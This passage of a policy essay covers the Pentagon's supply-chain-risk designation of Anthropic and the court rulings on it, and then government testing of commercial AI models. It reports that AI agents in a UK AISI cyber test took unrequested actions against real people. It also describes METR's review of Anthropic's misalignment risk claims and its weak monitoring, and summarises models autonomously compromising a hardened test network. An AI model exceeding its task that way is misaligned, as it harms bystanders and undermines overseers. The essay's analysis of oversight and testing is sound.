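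| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25, by 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

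Much of her reasoning depended on how Claude works. Once the Pentagon has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the copy does not change on its own. Anthropic can change Claude's behavior only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, yet federal agencies were working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

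The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court issued its final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, on September 25.

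Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the foreign operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority read "manipulate" broadly, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the law did not require a bad motive.

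The majority also answered the point that a delivered copy cannot change. It said that the military needs new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. That is true, but the Pentagon can test a new version and keep the old one if it dislikes the result. The refusal that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly in San Francisco is also less alarming than it sounds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

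Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group, explains that she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously." In her view, the law targeted "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

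The majority had a good textual argument for its reading of "any person," because Congress had written "an adversary" in the older law and chose a wider term in 2018. But that reading has no obvious limit, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. A secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. In this case Hegseth could meet that requirement with what the majority called "a clean break," without examining each use of Claude.

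The rulings are compatible on the two statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the rulings conflict on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. This timeline explains well why the dispute began, but not why Michael's memo listed hostility "through the press" among the things that raised the risk. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the law had not authorized the exclusion.

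### Since September

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. In April the government appealed Judge Lin's March order, so the San Francisco case may also continue for years.

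The designation under Section 4713 remains in force for now and bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on those systems. It is narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, which would have barred defense contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. The company told the courts that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business.

Removing Claude would take time, and the Pentagon had allowed 180 days for it. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported in the spring that the military was still using Claude, mainly through the Maven Smart System, and had relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran. Maven, which Google had left over its connection to drone strikes, was therefore using Anthropic's model to help with strikes. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare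 apparently did not prevent this, presumably because officers still approved the targets.

### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed that month to allow all lawful uses on classified networks. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post on the case, Anthropic's competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum.

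OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the wording on lawful use but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also planned to keep its own safeguards around the models. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater." He was criticizing a competitor that had just won his company's business, and outsiders cannot check whether he was right. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, they may restrict the military more effectively than Anthropic's usage policy did, since that policy had no technical enforcement.

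The Pentagon thus replaced a supplier within a day, at least on paper. This suggests that one company's refusal has little effect on what the military can do unless its model is much better than the others or its competitors also refuse. Some of the competitors' employees wanted them to refuse, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former judges and retired senior officers.

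### Elected officials or vendors

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the risks of military AI (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a secretary's budget, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses." On a practical level, if ten suppliers each set their own limits, an officer might have to know ten usage policies to run one operation.

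Anthropic did not dispute the general principle. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." He argued that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. A company that rates a crane for ten tons isn't making construction policy, and it would be negligent to approve a 20-ton lift. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic objected that Claude was unreliable. It is weaker for mass surveillance, which a more accurate model would make more effective. Anthropic's objection there was mostly political.

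The case for a supplier's limit on surveillance depends on gaps in the law. American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. A few records may reveal little, but a model could match millions of them to names and list everyone who attended a protest. An "any lawful use" term would let an agency use a commercial model for searches like those planned for Total Information Awareness, as long as each step was legal. On weapons, the term would allow anything that Directive 3000.09 allows, and the secretary can rewrite the directive.

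A gap in the law does not by itself entitle a company to fill it. But distinguishing between declining a contract and being punished for declining it resolves most of the dispute. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon could have let the contract end, which would have respected both the government's authority over military policy and the company's right to refuse work. Hegseth's designation instead heavily penalized the company for refusing, which other suppliers have presumably noticed.

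### Does a supplier's refusal count as oversight?

Anthropic did not answer to the people who ran the Pentagon's programs, so it met the basic definition of an outside overseer. It also knew its model better than any congressional committee could, and it set its limits before the military used the model.

But Anthropic could see almost nothing of what the military did with Claude. Unlike GAO's auditors, a supplier has only the information its customer chooses to give it, and it will not learn much if it cannot safely ask how its system is being used. One of Anthropic's executives asked about a particular operation, and the Pentagon later cited the question as a reason to exclude the company.

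Suppliers are also only partly independent of the Pentagon, which cannot dismiss a company's executives but can offer the company $200 million. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and Google abandoned its pledge once military work looked more attractive. A company may take a principled position partly because it helps recruit engineers or win customers. The public therefore cannot count on the limits lasting, even if both companies were sincere.

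The public cannot change these limits either. *The Enlightened Absolutists* makes this complaint about the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude: "Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow." The same was true of the two limits in the usage policy, except that a customer could refuse to sign. If a future company forbade its model from helping with air defense, voters would have no more say than they had over Anthropic's choices.

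The Pentagon can also avoid suppliers' limits by training a smaller model itself or downloading one whose developer has published the files. No usage policy would then prevent a research team from using the model to build a targeting system.

A supplier's refusal can still alert people who have the authority to act. Before the dispute, few members of Congress had reason to read the usage terms in a software contract. In June 2026, three months after the designation, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted its draft rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons, though no document shows that one led to the other. To make such warnings less dependent on a public fight, Congress could require the Pentagon to send the defense committees the usage terms of its main AI contracts and any limits that suppliers requested and it rejected. Congress could also let suppliers report suspected violations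 to GAO's cleared auditors without risking their contracts. Companies would then provide technical knowledge, while elected officials would decide what the military may do.

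## Government testing of commercial AI models

A commercial AI model can become useful to a military that did not commission it. Companies train models to write software because customers pay for it, and a model that is good at finding faults in a program is also good at finding ways to break into one. Skill at mathematics also helps with code-breaking. No defense ministry has to order this work, so Congress has no budget line to limit and DOT&E has no weapon program to put on its oversight list. Researchers at the company that trained a new model are usually the first to learn what it can do.

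Governments have asked to test commercial AI models themselves, preferably before public release. The two best-known testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Two institutes that cannot insist

Britain set up its AI testing institute, AISI, in November 2023, when leading companies at a summit at Bletchley Park agreed that governments could test their new models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a research organization within the UK science ministry. No act of Parliament gives it a right to see a model. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but two years later companies could still refuse to let the institute test theirs. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) described reports that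 the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. By November 10 the institute was testing an unreleased OpenAI model, so at least one of the refusals did not last.

The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. That November it formed a task force with the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and others to test models for national security risks.

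Civilian testers need partners in national security agencies because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. A company that wants to know whether its model gives away nuclear weapons information can't fully check the model's answers, since its staff may not lawfully know the right ones. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration tested whether Anthropic's Claude gave away such information. In Britain the partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

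### The American arrangements in late 2026

President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest AI models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

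The administration finalized its voluntary AI safety tests on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official would not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had still not released the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

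In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing might explain why the British institute had trouble getting models that autumn, but nobody can check this without the framework's text. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which may be too strong, since the program cannot block a launch. Still, a company that sells to the government would hesitate to decline to take part, especially after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

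The NSA has a key role in the program. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. CAISI has lost some of its distance from politics. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center's staff answered to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. The NSA brings expertise and secure computers that a standards agency lacks, but it also has an obvious use for a model that can break into networks. With CAISI no longer publishing its research, the public learns very little about what either agency finds.

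### A test on the hardest network

The British institute still publishes test results. On December 1, 2026, it reported how three OpenAI models had done on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. The models had to take control of the best-protected part of the network without human help. Unlike earlier networks, this one had no weak point deliberately left for them to find.

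| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. But the change is very large, since the first model to beat the institute's older, weakly defended network did so only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

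*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out the institute's many caveats. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One standard Windows defense was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most company networks today, did not rely on cloud services. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. However, a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

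These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra would do as well against a real company, where a security team would have had most of a day to notice the median attack. They weaken the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, presumably had the same advantages.

The testers also worked with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. This was the right condition for judging military value, because a government might obtain a version without the safeguards, and a thief who copied the model's files could try to remove them. Ordinary customers use the model with the safeguards on, and OpenAI ran its own tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse.

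### What the result obliged anyone to do

The British government learned from the result that a commercial product could, under favorable conditions, do the work of skilled attackers for the price of a hotel room. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organizations to reassess their defenses. The result also supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", a level of cyber capability defined in the company's safety framework.

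Nobody was legally required to act on these findings. OpenAI's own framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level, but the company can change the framework. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched it about a week later, and the public saw the results on December 1. The institute may well have told OpenAI and ministers what it had found before the launch, but it had no power to make the company wait.

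Because every new model passes Zero Energy, the institute can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is slightly better or far better, except by its speed and cost. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer." Irregular, a private testing firm that worked with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm's report, says the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test can still measure improvement because Astra failed most of the challenges. A government institute needs both kinds of test, and has to keep building new ones faster than companies train new models.

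Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken actions against real people that the task did not call for. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

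### A discovery that the companies reported themselves

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic algorithms that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws are mathematical, so they have existed for as long as the algorithms have. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

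Any intelligence service would want such a discovery, because it might help them read an adversary's messages. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." Other governments depended on Washington for information. The Record, a security news site, reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

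The public got a confusing account. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies issued a notice that found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the December 5 statements as a coordinated attempt to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

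Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published improved attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped find. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In December, however, some of the affected cryptography was in use, so publishing the methods would have helped attackers target anyone who had not yet replaced it.

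On the public evidence, the companies acted responsibly, but they made the decisions themselves, in consultation with an executive branch with mixed motives. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so it could gain from a delay in fixing a weakness that other countries share. There is no sign that it sought a delay here, and it publicly urged a faster switch. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws or keep them for intelligence use. The joint statement mentions neither this process nor whether anyone told Congress. A different company might have told nobody, and a government test of the finished model might not have revealed the discovery.

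### What a reviewer can learn from a company's files

Some outsiders review a company's evidence instead of testing its models. On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which occurs when models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

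METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but the reviewers attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

Reassurance based on a model's limited capability lasts only until the company trains a better one, which now takes months. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR these unflattering examples, but another company could withhold such examples, and a reviewer might never know.

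The review dealt with misaligned models, not military uses. METR could say that the evidence was too weak to support the company's confidence, but it could not replace that evidence with its own. A committee that asks a laboratory about a model's military capabilities will face the same limit, because it will also start from files that the laboratory has selected.

### Models that the testers may never see

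A military can retrain a commercial model on classified data, connect it to other software or obtain a version that refuses fewer requests. The result may be much more capable at military tasks than the model the institutes tested. The British institute has no right to test an American military version, and outsiders cannot tell whether the US framework covers one because it is unpublished. DOT&E might test a weapon that contains the model, but much of the military use of such models is for analysis and planning, which may never become part of a weapon program.

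Testing before release also misses models that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell and uses it only internally, a review tied to the launch date might never begin.

Testers depend on the developer even for the models they do see. The developer has to supply the model early enough and switch off its safeguards, and it knows far more than the testers about how to get the best performance from the model. The British institute's research leaders have included former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with that background know what to ask for, but they may also be reluctant to antagonize companies that could withdraw access or offer them their next job.

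### Should testing be compulsory?

Some of the pressure for compulsory testing comes from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the country should judge AI on verifiable evidence rather than "institutional faith."

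A few laws already require or allow some outside checks on AI developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and lets the European Commission examine those models itself. However, the act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

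David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The charge is that large companies favor expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, but a law could exempt every company that has not trained a frontier model, so that it applied to only a handful of very rich ones. It is harder to answer the practical objections that each additional tester is another place from which a model could leak and that American law cannot compel a Chinese laboratory to submit its models.

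The power to block a model also worries people who want more oversight. An administration that labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk over a contract dispute could have used a licensing power against the company in the same dispute. CAISI would have difficulty resisting such pressure while its staff report to the White House.

Congress could reduce this danger by making the test compulsory without letting officials veto the release. A developer would submit each frontier model before using it widely, inside the company or outside, and wait 30 days, as the Pentagon must before starting a special access program. The testers would send full results to the defense and intelligence committees and publish a summary. Thirty days looks long enough to test hacking ability, since the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, though only because it had already spent five months building the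 network. If the results were alarming, Congress or a court would have to act within the 30 days, and Congress rarely moves that fast.

The same law would have to cover government customers. It could require an agency that retrained a model for military use to send the new version back to cleared testers before relying on it. Without that clause, a version that helps plan air strikes could go untested, even though the company would have to submit its commercial version for testing.
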